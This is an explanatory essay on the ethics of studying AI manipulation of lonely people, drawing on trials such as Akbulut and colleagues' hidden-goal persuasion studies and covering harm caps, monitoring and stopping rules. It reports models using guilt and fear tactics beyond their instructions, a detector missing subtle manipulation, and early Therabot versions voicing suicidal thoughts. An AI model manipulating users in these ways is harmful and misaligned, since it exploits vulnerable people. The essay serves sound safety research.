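Akbulut and colleagues tried to limit harm mainly by strictly capping the stakes. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, in nine studies, with one each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-work platforms, including 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

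About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

The researchers invented almost everything that participants could choose. The policies concerned real issues, such as police use of facial recognition, but the campaign groups asking for donations did not exist, and participants had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look the groups up. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between two fictitious funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

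Participants appeared to be risking only bonus money. They could give up some or all of a bonus, worth $3 in the American policy study, to support a campaign group or try a supplement. In the American finance study, they could keep an extra $1 or put it into an investment that seemed able to double or halve it. No investment took place, and participants were told this in a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

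The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many people switched to the side the cards or the AI favoured, out of those who started on the other side. It also shows how many of all participants committed bonus money.

| | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
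| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance. Compared with the cards, the version told to manipulate multiplied the odds of switching funds by 3.4 and the odds of investing the bonus by 1.5. In the policy studies, it doubled the odds of switching sides and raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to 40%, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, neither version clearly increased spending. Telling the AI to manipulate usually added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal.

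These results are better evidence of influence than of harm. Someone who moved her imaginary savings into the steady fund, or came to support a high-speed railway, was not obviously worse off. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments may have contributed to the changes. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so researchers shouldn't assume that an exposure with mild effects in one country will be mild in another.

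Akbulut and colleagues hold that causing real harm in experiments on people is indefensible. They also hold that every attempt at manipulation causes process harm, yet they told a model to manipulate thousands of people. Their position makes sense only if "real harm" means damage to participants' money, health or other interests. The paper gives no figures for distress or other adverse events.

The researchers leave vulnerable populations to future work, along with subjects such as mental health, companionship and romance. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) reports that the company is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs. Studying loneliness would raise many of the same difficulties.

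### How caps on stakes, content and exposure can fail

A cap on stakes can fail because influence may spread from an invented choice to a real one. Akbulut and colleagues offered finance participants a consultation with a professional adviser about applying their chosen strategy to their own finances. A participant who had come to prefer risky funds during the study might have moved her real savings into them, whether or not she saw the adviser. In the invented study, a participant who feels too guilty to cancel the extra feature might also keep paying for a commercial companion app she had meant to give up. The team should ask about such subscriptions at the start and check on them later.

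A content cap can fail because the model departs from its instructions. In the policy studies, the model given only a hidden goal used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies, compared with 30.3% for the model told to use them. Some of those replies may have followed its instructions, since a reply can play on guilt or fear without containing a lie. But the model hadn't been told to use these tactics, so a team can't assume that a model will use only the tactics the team has listed.

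A filter can catch some of these departures. Akbulut and colleagues used a second model to detect manipulative tactics, and it found about 94% of them in a set of clear examples. On a set of harder cases, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Suppose that the 150 people in the manipulative group receive 20 replies in each of three sessions, or 9,000 in all, and that 1% of the replies break the content cap. A filter that catches 94% of these would let through about

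9,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 ≈ 5 replies,

and more if the breaches were subtle. Even experts and ordinary raters disagreed about which of the harder replies were manipulative, so the team should ban specific things, such as any mention of self-harm, rather than "cruel" or "excessive" messages.

It would be safer to write the pleas in advance and have the software insert them, so that the model handles only the ordinary conversation. This makes the chatbot less realistic, but the board can then read every plea before approving the study. A plea that seems harmless on paper, such as "please don't leave me", can still hurt a widow who has just described her husband's funeral. The filter should therefore check participants' messages too, and withhold the plea after any mention of death, abuse or self-harm.

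Akbulut and colleagues also tested the model on simulated users, partly because this let them push the model harder than would have been acceptable with people. The model with a hidden goal used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users, more than twice the rate with real participants. Simulations are therefore good for discovering what can go wrong, but not for predicting how often it will happen with real participants.

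Safety rules can also weaken the manipulation so much that researchers learn nothing from the study. Participants in the health studies found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other studies did, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards were partly responsible. If researchers use a dull, evasive chatbot to manipulate lonely people, they may upset some of them without learning how a commercial chatbot would affect them.

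An exposure cap is the easiest limit to enforce, since a server can close a conversation after 20 minutes. But it can't stop someone from lying awake afterwards or opening another companion app for comfort. Duration is also a poor measure of intensity, because one sentence can do more damage than an hour of flattery. Researchers often set a minimum exposure instead, as Akbulut and colleagues did by requiring five exchanges. That guarantees that the AI has a chance to influence participants, but it could prolong an upsetting conversation with a vulnerable person just to collect data.

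Designers of AI therapy in virtual reality have a similar problem, since a scene meant to help a patient face a trauma can make the trauma worse. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* (Rahangdale, Schildkraut and Wadsworth, 2025) proposes rating each possible harm by its likelihood and impact, then setting limits on intensity and thresholds for pausing. The ratings are for deciding which harms to tackle first and aren't clinical measurements. The tools are prototypes that nobody has yet validated.

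### Calculating the expected harm

The cap on total harm starts from a simple calculation. If 150 people talk to the manipulative chatbot and each has a 4% chance of marked distress, the expected number of cases is

150 × 0.04 = 6.

The team first has to define "marked distress", for example as a large rise in a distress questionnaire score that lasts into the next day. It should also estimate how many people would become distressed without the plea. If the rate in the neutral group were 1%, the plea would have caused about four or five of the six cases.

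The 4% estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. If two of the 60 robust adults in the first stage had marked distress, the true rate among such adults could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. That would mean between one and 17 cases among 150 people, and lonely adults may react worse. Even if the rate were exactly 4%, the chance of ten or more cases would be about 8%. The cap limits only the harm the team plans for, so the team needs separate rules for halting a study that goes worse than planned.

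Adding up cases also treats them as equal, but one suicide attempt is far worse than six bad nights. The team should list serious harms separately and not run the study if it foresees a real chance of any of them.

### Whether more precision is worth more distress

With 150 people in each group, the margin of error on the plea's effect is about 11 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The team would have to expose 600 lonely adults to the plea, and the expected number of cases would rise to

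600 × 0.04 = 24.

Reducing the margin to between 5 and 6 points would cause marked distress to eighteen more people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision the result will inform. Suppose a regulator would ban the plea if it raised the share of people who kept paying by at least 10 points. If the smaller study found an effect of 30 points, the interval would run from about 19 to 41, and the regulator could act without the larger study, so the extra distress would achieve nothing. If it found 18 points, the interval would run from about 7 to 29, and a larger study might settle the matter by narrowing it to between 12 and 24.

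The team can't know which result it will get, so it should plan for 150 participants and agree with the board beforehand which results would justify recruiting more. The plan should include a statistical correction for looking at the data twice. To recruit more people, the team would also need the board to approve a higher cap on total harm.

Enlarging only the neutral group would add some precision without exposing anyone else to the plea. With 150 people in the manipulative group and 600 in the neutral group, the margin falls from about 11 points to 9. But even an unlimited neutral group couldn't bring it below 8, because the uncertainty from having only 150 people in the manipulative group would remain.

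Many researchers think it is unethical to run a study that is too small, usually meaning one with less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect that matters. Bacchetti, Wolf and colleagues (2005), in *Ethics and Sample Size*, argue that the ethical danger lies in the other direction. The total burden on participants grows in proportion to their number, n, while the value of the study grows more slowly. If its value is proportional to its precision, the value per participant is proportional to

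√n ÷ n = 1 ÷ √n,

so a study four times as large has half the value per participant. In one of their examples, in which taking part is a heavy burden, the study is no longer worth that burden once it has more than about 130 people per group. At that size it has only a 53% chance of detecting the effect.

This is a good argument against enlarging a risky study out of habit, but taken alone it would favour a study too small to inform any decision. The team also needs to decide how precise the result must be, at a minimum, to inform the regulator. *The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference* supports basing the sample size on a difference that would matter to patients, and argues that keeping a trial small matters most when the trial is risky.

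A board should also be sceptical of a calculation that seems to prove a team needs 600 people. *Current sample size conventions* (Bacchetti, 2010) cites a check of trials in four leading medical journals. In that check, more than half of the planned sample sizes were wrong by a factor of more than two, because researchers had misjudged how much their results would vary.

### Component analysis and the net risks test

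After estimating the harm, a board has to decide whether the study's benefits justify it. The board should count only benefits that depend on the plea. For example, the team plans to introduce every participant to a befriending charity. These introductions may do participants more good than the plea does harm, but they can't justify the plea because the team could make them without it.

Ethicists have developed two methods that avoid this mistake by judging each part of a study separately. One is component analysis, which Charles Weijer developed with Paul Miller and explains in *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* (2004). The board first separates procedures that might benefit participants from those that only answer the research question. A treatment is acceptable only if experts honestly disagree about whether it or an alternative is better for the patient. For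 procedures that only answer the question, such as an extra blood test, researchers must keep the risk as low as good science allows, and the knowledge gained must justify the remaining risk. If participants cannot consent, that risk must be no more than slightly above minimal.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller, the bioethicist who questioned symptom-provoking studies, objected that many procedures belong in both categories. For example, a brain scan done purely for research occasionally finds a treatable tumour. Their net risks test applies a single standard to every procedure. The board compares each procedure's risks and benefits for participants with those of the available alternatives, including doing nothing. If participants would be better off with an alternative, the difference is a net risk. The board then judges whether each net risk is tolerable and justified by the knowledge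 expected from the study, and finally considers all the net risks together.

Supporters of component analysis objected to the net risks test. *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) argues that the test fails to protect participants, to let research proceed or to set consistent standards. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* is more conciliatory, arguing that both methods identify uncompensated risks better than conventional reviews do.

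The dispute makes little difference to the plea, which offers participants nothing under either method. It could matter for the chatbot as a whole if the team believed that talking to it would relieve loneliness. Under component analysis, the board would have to decide whether the chatbot was a treatment. Under the net risks test, the board could make a simpler and more useful comparison between the manipulative chatbot and the same chatbot without the plea, which would obviously be better for participants. The test's final step also suits a study with several sessions, because three mildly upsetting conversations could together leave someone attached to the chatbot and ashamed of the attachment.

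### Whether consenting adults need a fixed ceiling

Neither method sets a level of risk that is always too high for adults who can consent, and neither does the Common Rule. The Nuremberg Code, written after the experiments in Nazi concentration camps, forbids research that is expected to kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers are also subjects.

The philosopher Alex London has proposed a more general ceiling: research should be no riskier than similar activities that society already accepts, such as firefighting. In *Limits to research risks*, Miller and Joffe reply that society can be wrong about what it accepts, and argue against any ceiling fixed in advance. They point to Walter Reed's experiments in Cuba around 1900, which deliberately exposed volunteers to yellow fever. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and a researcher who experimented on himself died. But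 the disease was killing 10% to 60% of those who caught it, and Miller and Joffe think similar risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency.

Miller and Joffe are much more cautious about ordinary research. Living organ donors accept a roughly 0.03% to 0.5% risk of dying from surgery to help someone who will very probably benefit. Miller and Joffe doubt that the same risk would be justified if the organ went to a laboratory, because any one study may lead to nothing. They also warn that serious harm to participants could damage public trust in research.

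The invented study has the same weakness, since the regulator may ignore its results. It also lacks the informed consent that Miller and Joffe assume. Volunteers for a crisis helpline accept upsetting conversations to help others, but they know what sort of calls to expect. Participants in authorised deception know only that the chatbot may upset them, not how or why. A fixed ceiling is therefore reasonable here even if it isn't for other research with consenting adults. If the team foresees a real chance of serious or lasting harm to anyone, it should redesign the study, however valuable the results might be.

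### Lowering the caps for vulnerable people

A cap that is safe for most participants may be too high for others. Most adults can lose $10 without noticing. Someone in debt may need that money for a bill, and if losing it overdraws her account, her bank might charge her $35. A $10 refund two weeks later would not cover the fee. The team can avoid this by putting the subscription decision in the last session, then debriefing and paying everyone the same day.

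The team should adjust the exposure cap in a similar way. It should hold sessions early in the day, because twenty minutes with the chatbot may be harmless at noon but keep a poor sleeper awake all night if it comes just before bed. Early sessions also leave time to phone people afterwards.

The total can hide these differences. Suppose that 15 of the 150 people in the manipulative group have a 22% chance of marked distress, and the other 135 have a 2% chance. The expected number of cases is

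15 × 0.22 + 135 × 0.02 = 6.

The study stays within its cap, but 15 participants, a tenth of the total, bear more than half of the expected harm. Replacing them with people at the lower risk would reduce the expected number of cases of harm to three.

The team therefore needs to limit each person's risk as well as the total. It can't calculate anyone's risk precisely, but it can ask about debt and sleep, as well as controlling relationships, during screening. It should keep people at high risk out of the live experiment. Some of them could still read the plea in a transcript, with a researcher present, and explain what it would have made them want to do.

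## Monitoring participants and stopping the study

Some participants will probably react badly even with every cap in place, so the team has to notice in time to help them. It also has to decide beforehand which events would lead it to end one person's participation or halt the whole study.

### How quickly each layer can respond

No single monitoring method catches every problem, so a study needs several. They differ in what they can detect and in how long a participant in trouble has to wait for help.

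| Layer | What it can detect | Delay before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Worrying words in the chat | Seconds if the software pauses the chat, otherwise until someone reads the alert |
| Exit button | Anything that makes a participant want to stop | None, if she presses it |
| Distress ratings | Distress that she is willing to report | Until the next rating |
| On-call clinician | Danger in a flagged chat or on the phone | Minutes to a few hours |
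| Routine human review of transcripts | Problems that the software missed | Up to several days |
| Safety monitoring board | Patterns across many participants | Weeks or months, unless something triggers an urgent meeting |

*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed people who had signed up to use Clare, a mental health chatbot. When they joined, 86% were lonelier than normal. Software screened for signs of suicidal thoughts and directed people to crisis services. No clinician watched the conversations live, but two members of the research team read anonymised transcripts twice a week.

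Reading transcripts twice a week is a good way to find faults in the software, but it can't catch a crisis the same night. Suppose the reviewers read them at 9 a.m. on Mondays and Thursdays. If a participant writes at 11 p.m. on Thursday that she wants to die, they won't see it for 82 hours. If she writes at 11 p.m. on Sunday, they still won't see it for ten. Three-sevenths of the week falls in the three-day gap between reviews and four-sevenths in the four-day gap, so the average wait for a message sent at a random time is

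3/7 × 1.5 + 4/7 × 2 ≈ 1.8 days.

Anonymising the transcripts adds another problem, because a reviewer who finds a cry for help may not know whom to phone.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster system. Software alerted clinicians whenever a participant appeared to be at risk of harming themselves or others, or of being harmed, and a clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours. Over two weeks, 10 of the 125 participants triggered an alert, and none needed a phone call. The five alerts about self-harm came from people who mentioned death in another context or said things such as that they felt like a burden. The team had deliberately made the software oversensitive, which is sensible when a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time. The team had also excluded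 anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so researchers who screen participants less carefully should expect more alerts, and more serious ones.

Two hours is still too slow for the invented study, whose sessions last 20 minutes. An automatic flag should pause the chat at once and show a plain message with a crisis number, and a clinician should phone the participant within minutes. This is feasible because the team chooses when sessions take place. Three 20-minute sessions for each of 300 people add up to 300 hours of conversation, and several people can talk to the chatbot at once while one clinician is on call. Nights between sessions are harder to cover. The team needs a phone line that is staffed overnight, or it must tell participants clearly that it can't help at night and who can.

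### What automatic flags miss

Automatic flags are useful only if they catch most dangerous conversations. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports how Slingshot checked the safety software of its therapy chatbot, Ash. A language model searched 20,000 real conversations and marked 800 as showing a high risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash's software had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the 344 it had not flagged and judged 80 of them to be high-risk.

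The report gives a failure rate of only 0.38%, because Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of the 80 and just three of the 800 had slipped through entirely. That is a reasonable way to judge a product, but a research team needs to know how often its alarm will stay silent. If all 456 flagged conversations really were high-risk, the software missed

80 ÷ (456 + 80) ≈ 15%.

The true figure could be higher, since the count omits dangerous conversations that the language model also missed. The invented team can't rely on a chatbot's good replies either, because its own chatbot has instructions to make people feel guilty. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* argues for continuous oversight that is independent of the chatbot, partly because people may turn to a chatbot in a crisis instead of a professional. In a manipulation study, the software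 that looks for danger should be separate from the software that delivers the plea.

Flags also can't detect what participants don't type, so the team has to ask each of them how they are after the session and again the next morning.

### Staff interventions in the Therabot trial

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, gives some idea of how often staff may have to step in. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 104 were in a control group, which was on a waiting list. The other 106 could use Therabot as much as they liked for four weeks. On average they sent 260 messages and used it for just over six hours,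 and their symptoms improved more than the control group's.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The chatbot was by then much better than its earlier versions. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version expressed suicidal thoughts of its own and the second kept blaming users' parents for their problems.

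According to Crisis Now, when someone seemed to be in danger, Therabot continued the conversation and tried to help, a flashing button offered a direct connection to crisis services, and a member of the care team called or texted the person. The invented team should copy the button and the call or text, but it shouldn't let a manipulative chatbot continue the conversation.

The 15 interventions show how often staff had to step in, but not how often Therabot did harm. The participants were already unwell, and some would have had suicidal thoughts anyway. Staff also had no chats to read from people on the waiting list, so they were less likely to notice when someone in that group was in danger. The figure is more useful for planning staffing. The Therabot group spent about 650 hours with the chatbot, and staff made one safety intervention for every 44 hours of use. At that rate, the invented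 study's 300 hours of conversation would require about seven interventions. This is only a rough estimate, because its participants should be less ill than Therabot's but will be talking to a chatbot that may upset them.

### Four weeks with chatbots that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had human experiences and showed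 an interest in getting closer to the user. Half the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half discussed British politics.

The researchers controlled the friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity at different strengths. This kept the exposure stable. When simulated users asked for a different style of conversation, the steered model hardly changed, while models told how to behave moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

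The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones. Most of the measures run from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
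| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People also became sadder each week about the conversations ending, especially if their chatbot was friendly. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that the friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

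These people were not necessarily dependent on the chatbot. The researchers classified them by whether their ratings tended to rise or fall, so someone would count even if their sadness rose and their enjoyment fell only very slightly. The study also found no effect on emotional or social health, which is reassuring because its estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. But participants were a cross-section of British adults, and an average could hide serious harm to a few lonely ones.

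Two of the results matter for monitoring. A team that asks only whether participants enjoyed the conversation could miss growing attachment, so it should also ask how they would feel if they couldn't talk to the chatbot again. Attachment was strongest with the moderately friendly version rather than the most extreme one, so a team that increases its chatbot's intensity in stages can't assume that each milder version is safer in every way.

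### What an unused harm button shows

Participants in the British trial could press a "Report Harm" button during every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only for technical problems, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study.

Nobody used the button to report psychological harm in roughly 37,500 conversations, which is some evidence that serious harm was rare. Participants did use it to report technical problems, so at least some people found it and somebody received the alerts. If everyone who had been seriously harmed would have pressed it, the true rate of serious harm would very probably be below 0.2%.

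It is unlikely that everyone would have. Suppose that the chatbot seriously harmed 1% of the 1,996 people who used it, and that one in ten of them would have pressed the button. The expected number of presses would be

1,996 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 2,

and there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing none. People press a harm button only if they recognise that something is harming them, connect it with the chatbot and think that it is serious enough to report. Someone who has become attached to a chatbot may feel that it is the best part of her day.

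The button also worked only during conversations. The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and anyone who felt worse after losing access could not use the button. The low dropout rate is not conclusive either. About 91% of those who started completed the trial, but one of the weekly tasks had participants discuss their willingness to continue in the study, as part of research on how AI influences people. The results of that task have not yet been reported.

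A generic chatbot can soon come to seem like a familiar companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain study chatbot once a week. By the third week, their perceptions of the study chatbot and their own companions had begun to converge. The invented study has three sessions, so a participant may find the chatbot hardest to leave in the last one. Her right to withdraw therefore isn't enough protection, and the team must be ready to withdraw her.

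### When to end one person's participation

A stopping rule for one person should be specific enough that a tired research assistant can apply it without debate. Rahangdale and colleagues give examples for AI-assisted therapy in virtual reality. The session should pause or end if the patient's distress stays at 7 out of 10 or higher for more than 60 seconds, she begins to feel detached from herself or her surroundings, she has marked motion sickness, or a clinician thinks she is physically unstable, for example hyperventilating or about to faint.

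The first rule needs adapting for a text chat, where no therapist is watching. The invented team could ask for a distress rating before the session, every five minutes during it and at the end. If someone answers 7 or more, the software pauses the chat and asks again after a minute. Distress that began just after one rating could still go unnoticed for almost five minutes. More frequent ratings would shorten this delay, but they would make the conversation feel like a medical examination and might reveal that the team expects the chatbot to upset people.

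A fixed threshold is also unfair because participants start at different levels of distress. If the threshold is 7, someone who always rates their distress at 6 reaches it with a one-point rise, while someone who goes from 0 to 5 doesn't reach it, even though their reaction may have been much worse. The team should therefore also set a limit on how far a rating can rise above the participant's starting level.

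| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Any mention of suicide or self-harm | Pause the chat, phone at once, no further contact with the chatbot |
| Distress of 7 or more, still there a minute later | End the session and phone the same day |
| Distress at least 4 points higher than before the session | End the session and phone the same day |
| Distress still raised the next morning | No further sessions |
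| A missed rating after a difficult session | Phone, and hold the next session until she answers |
| Fear for the chatbot's welfare, or a belief that it needs her | A clinician decides whether she should continue |

Like the screening cut-offs, these numbers are judgements, but the team can check them in the first stage. If a third of the robust adults reach the limits, either the limits are too strict or the plea is too harsh, and the team should be able to find out which through interviews.

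These rules, like the limits participants set for themselves, should apply even if a participant wants to continue. The on-call clinician should also be able to end someone's participation for reasons not in the table, without asking the lead researcher.

### Who can stop the whole study

A safety monitoring board is a group independent of the researchers that reviews adverse events during a study and can recommend stopping it. The ethics board, by contrast, usually judges the plan before anyone takes part. The monitoring board needs at least a clinician, a statistician and someone who works with isolated people, and no member should gain from the study's success.

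Rahangdale and colleagues propose a similar body for virtual-reality therapy, with a clinician, a software developer, an ethicist, a privacy lawyer and a patient or carer. It would meet about four times a year, and sooner after an adverse event or a major software update. Ideally, its decisions would be binding. Quarterly meetings might suit a clinic that uses the same system for years, but the invented study could expose all 150 people in the manipulative group between two such meetings. Its board should therefore meet after a set number of people have finished, rather than on set dates.

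The team also has to pause enrolment while it waits. Suppose ten people a week join the manipulative group, and each takes two weeks to complete the three sessions. By the time the twentieth person finishes, about 20 more will have joined. If the board then decides the plea is too dangerous, it will be too late to protect those later participants.

The board, but not the researchers, should see the results for each group separately. Researchers who know the plea is working may be reluctant to stop the study, and if they know it is failing, they may be tempted to make it harsher. Anyone on the team should be able to pause the study, but only the board should be able to restart it.

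A single suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency should lead to a pause in the study, whatever its apparent cause. So should a failure of the safety system, such as an alert that nobody answered, even if the participant turned out to be fine.

### Counting cases

For more common harms, the board needs to distinguish bad luck from a dangerous study. The hypothetical team planned for marked distress in 4% of the people who hear the plea. Suppose the team will tolerate 5%, and the board reviews the manipulative group after 20 people have finished and again after 40. The study stops if there have been at least four cases by the first review or at least six in total by the second.

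If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k cases among n people is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. With a true rate of 5%, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cases among the first 20 people are about 35.8%, 37.7%, 18.9% and 6.0%. They add up to 98.4%, so the rule would wrongly stop an acceptable study at the first review about 1.6% of the time.

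The chance of six or more cases among 40 people is about 1.4%. Adding the chances for the two reviews gives an upper limit of 3.0% for the chance of stopping wrongly at either one. The exact figure is 2.4%, because the sum counts studies that would fail both tests twice.

| True rate of marked distress | Stops at the first review | Stops by the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 13% | 25% |
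| 20% | 59% | 86% |

The rule works well if the plea's true rate of cases is 20%, four times what the team will tolerate. The chance of at least six cases among 40 people is then 84%, and the chance that the study stops at either the first or second review is 86%. But if the true rate is 10%, the study gets past both reviews three-quarters of the time. By the end, it would have caused about 15 cases among 150 people, when the team had planned for six.

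One remedy is to add a third review after 80 people, with a limit of nine cases. This would stop a study with a true rate of 10% at least 41% of the time, and would raise the chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable study to no more than 4.3%. Another is to lower the limit and stop at three cases among the first 20 people. This would stop a study with a true rate of 10% in 32% of cases and one with a rate of 20% in 79%, but it would also stop 7.5% of acceptable studies.

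Trial designers often try hard to avoid false alarms, because stopping a drug trial can deprive patients of a good treatment. The invented study offers its participants no treatment, so a false alarm mostly wastes time and money. The board could reasonably pause the study at three cases to look at each one closely, and stop it at four. No limit can protect the first 20 people. At a true rate of 20%, about four of them will suffer marked distress before the rule can take effect, which is a good reason to start with robust adults and a mild plea.

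### A Bayesian stopping rule

The rule above depends on how often a study would stop if the true rate were 5%. A Bayesian rule instead uses the results so far to calculate the probability that the true rate is above 5%. The board starts with a prior, which is its belief about the rate before the study, and updates it as results come in.

Suppose that the board's prior is worth as much as having seen 20 earlier people, one of whom became distressed. Statisticians write this as a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has an average of 5%. After x cases among n people, it becomes

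Beta(1 + x, 19 + n − x).

Before the study, this prior gives a 38% probability that the rate is above 5%. The table shows how the results would change that.

| Cases so far | Average estimate of the rate | Probability that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 10% | 87% |
| 4 of 20 | 12.5% | 96% |
| 5 of 40 | 10% | 93% |
| 6 of 40 | 11.7% | 97% |

If the board stops the study once the probability passes 95%, it will stop at four cases among 20 people or six among 40, as before. The Bayesian version is easier to explain to non-statisticians, and the board can update it after every participant instead of waiting for a planned review. But the more often the board looks, the more likely it is to stop an acceptable study by chance, so the team should simulate the rule beforehand to see how often that would happen.

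The main danger is an optimistic prior. Suppose the first stage produced two cases among 60 robust adults, and the team treats this as equally good evidence about lonely ones. Its prior is then Beta(2, 58). After four cases among the first 20 lonely adults, the probability that the rate is above 5% is only 80%, and the study continues because the earlier results from people with plenty of friends offset the new cases. The team should give those earlier results much less weight, and the safety monitoring board should approve the prior before it sees any data.

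### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Early reports of chatbot studies often say that there were no adverse events. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, report none in a pilot study in which 19 students used a chatbot between group counselling sessions. To see how much reassurance this offers, suppose that each person has a probability p of being harmed. The chance that nobody among n people is harmed is

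(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no events among 60 people, the true rate could still be about 3 ÷ 60 = 5%, which would mean seven or eight cases among the 150 people due to hear the plea. With 19 people, the rule gives 16%, and the exact calculation gives 15%. The students had also exchanged a median of only 15 messages with the chatbot in about a month, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a current psychiatric disorder, so the study is even weaker evidence about heavy use by vulnerable people.

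To show that a harm affects fewer than 1% of participants, the team would need about 300 people to hear the plea without a single case, twice as many as it plans to expose. The study is therefore too small to rule out rare, serious harms, even if none occur among its participants.

### Telling harm from ordinary distress

Lonely people have bad weeks whether or not they are in a study. If six of the 40 people who hear the plea become distressed, the cause may be the plea or something unrelated, such as the approach of Christmas. Comparing them with the neutral group helps to show which. The plea is probably the main cause if none of the neutral group's 40 members become distressed, but probably not if five do.

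In Schäfer and colleagues' study of Clare, distress had fallen slightly and loneliness had risen slightly after four weeks among the 52 people with complete results. Because the study had no control group, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Clare caused either change. Most of the 348 people who started using Clare were missing from these results and may have fared quite differently.

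A control group can't settle the matter quickly, though. Suppose that four of the first 20 people in the manipulative group become distressed and none of the first 20 in the neutral group do. If these four would have become distressed anyway, the chance that random assignment put them all in the manipulative group is

C(20, 4) ÷ C(40, 4) = 4,845 ÷ 91,390 ≈ 5%.

Even such a lopsided result is therefore only moderately strong evidence that the plea caused the harm. The board shouldn't wait for proof before it stops the study, because getting that proof would put more participants at risk.

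The comparison is fair only if the team looks equally hard for harm in both groups. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with heart-surgery patients in India. Patients with the chatbot will have daily check-ins and continuous heart monitoring, while the others will have ordinary care and follow-up phone calls. The researchers assessing outcomes won't know which group a patient was in, but nurses may still notice minor problems in the chatbot group that nobody would spot in the other. The invented team can avoid this by giving both groups the same ratings, flags and phone calls.

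The neutral chatbot may also do harm. In the British trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot and gets a dry answer about billing might feel rejected. If distress is high in both groups, the board should still pause the study, because the questionnaires or the conversations may be hurting people. To measure that, the team would need a third group that doesn't talk to a chatbot.

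### How stopping early distorts the results

A study that stops because of many bad reactions will usually overestimate how common they are. The stopping rule selects the studies with the most cases, and some of those cases are due to chance. The table gives the average rate the team would observe if the study stopped at the first review.

| True rate | Average observed rate in studies that stop after 20 people |
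|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 26% |

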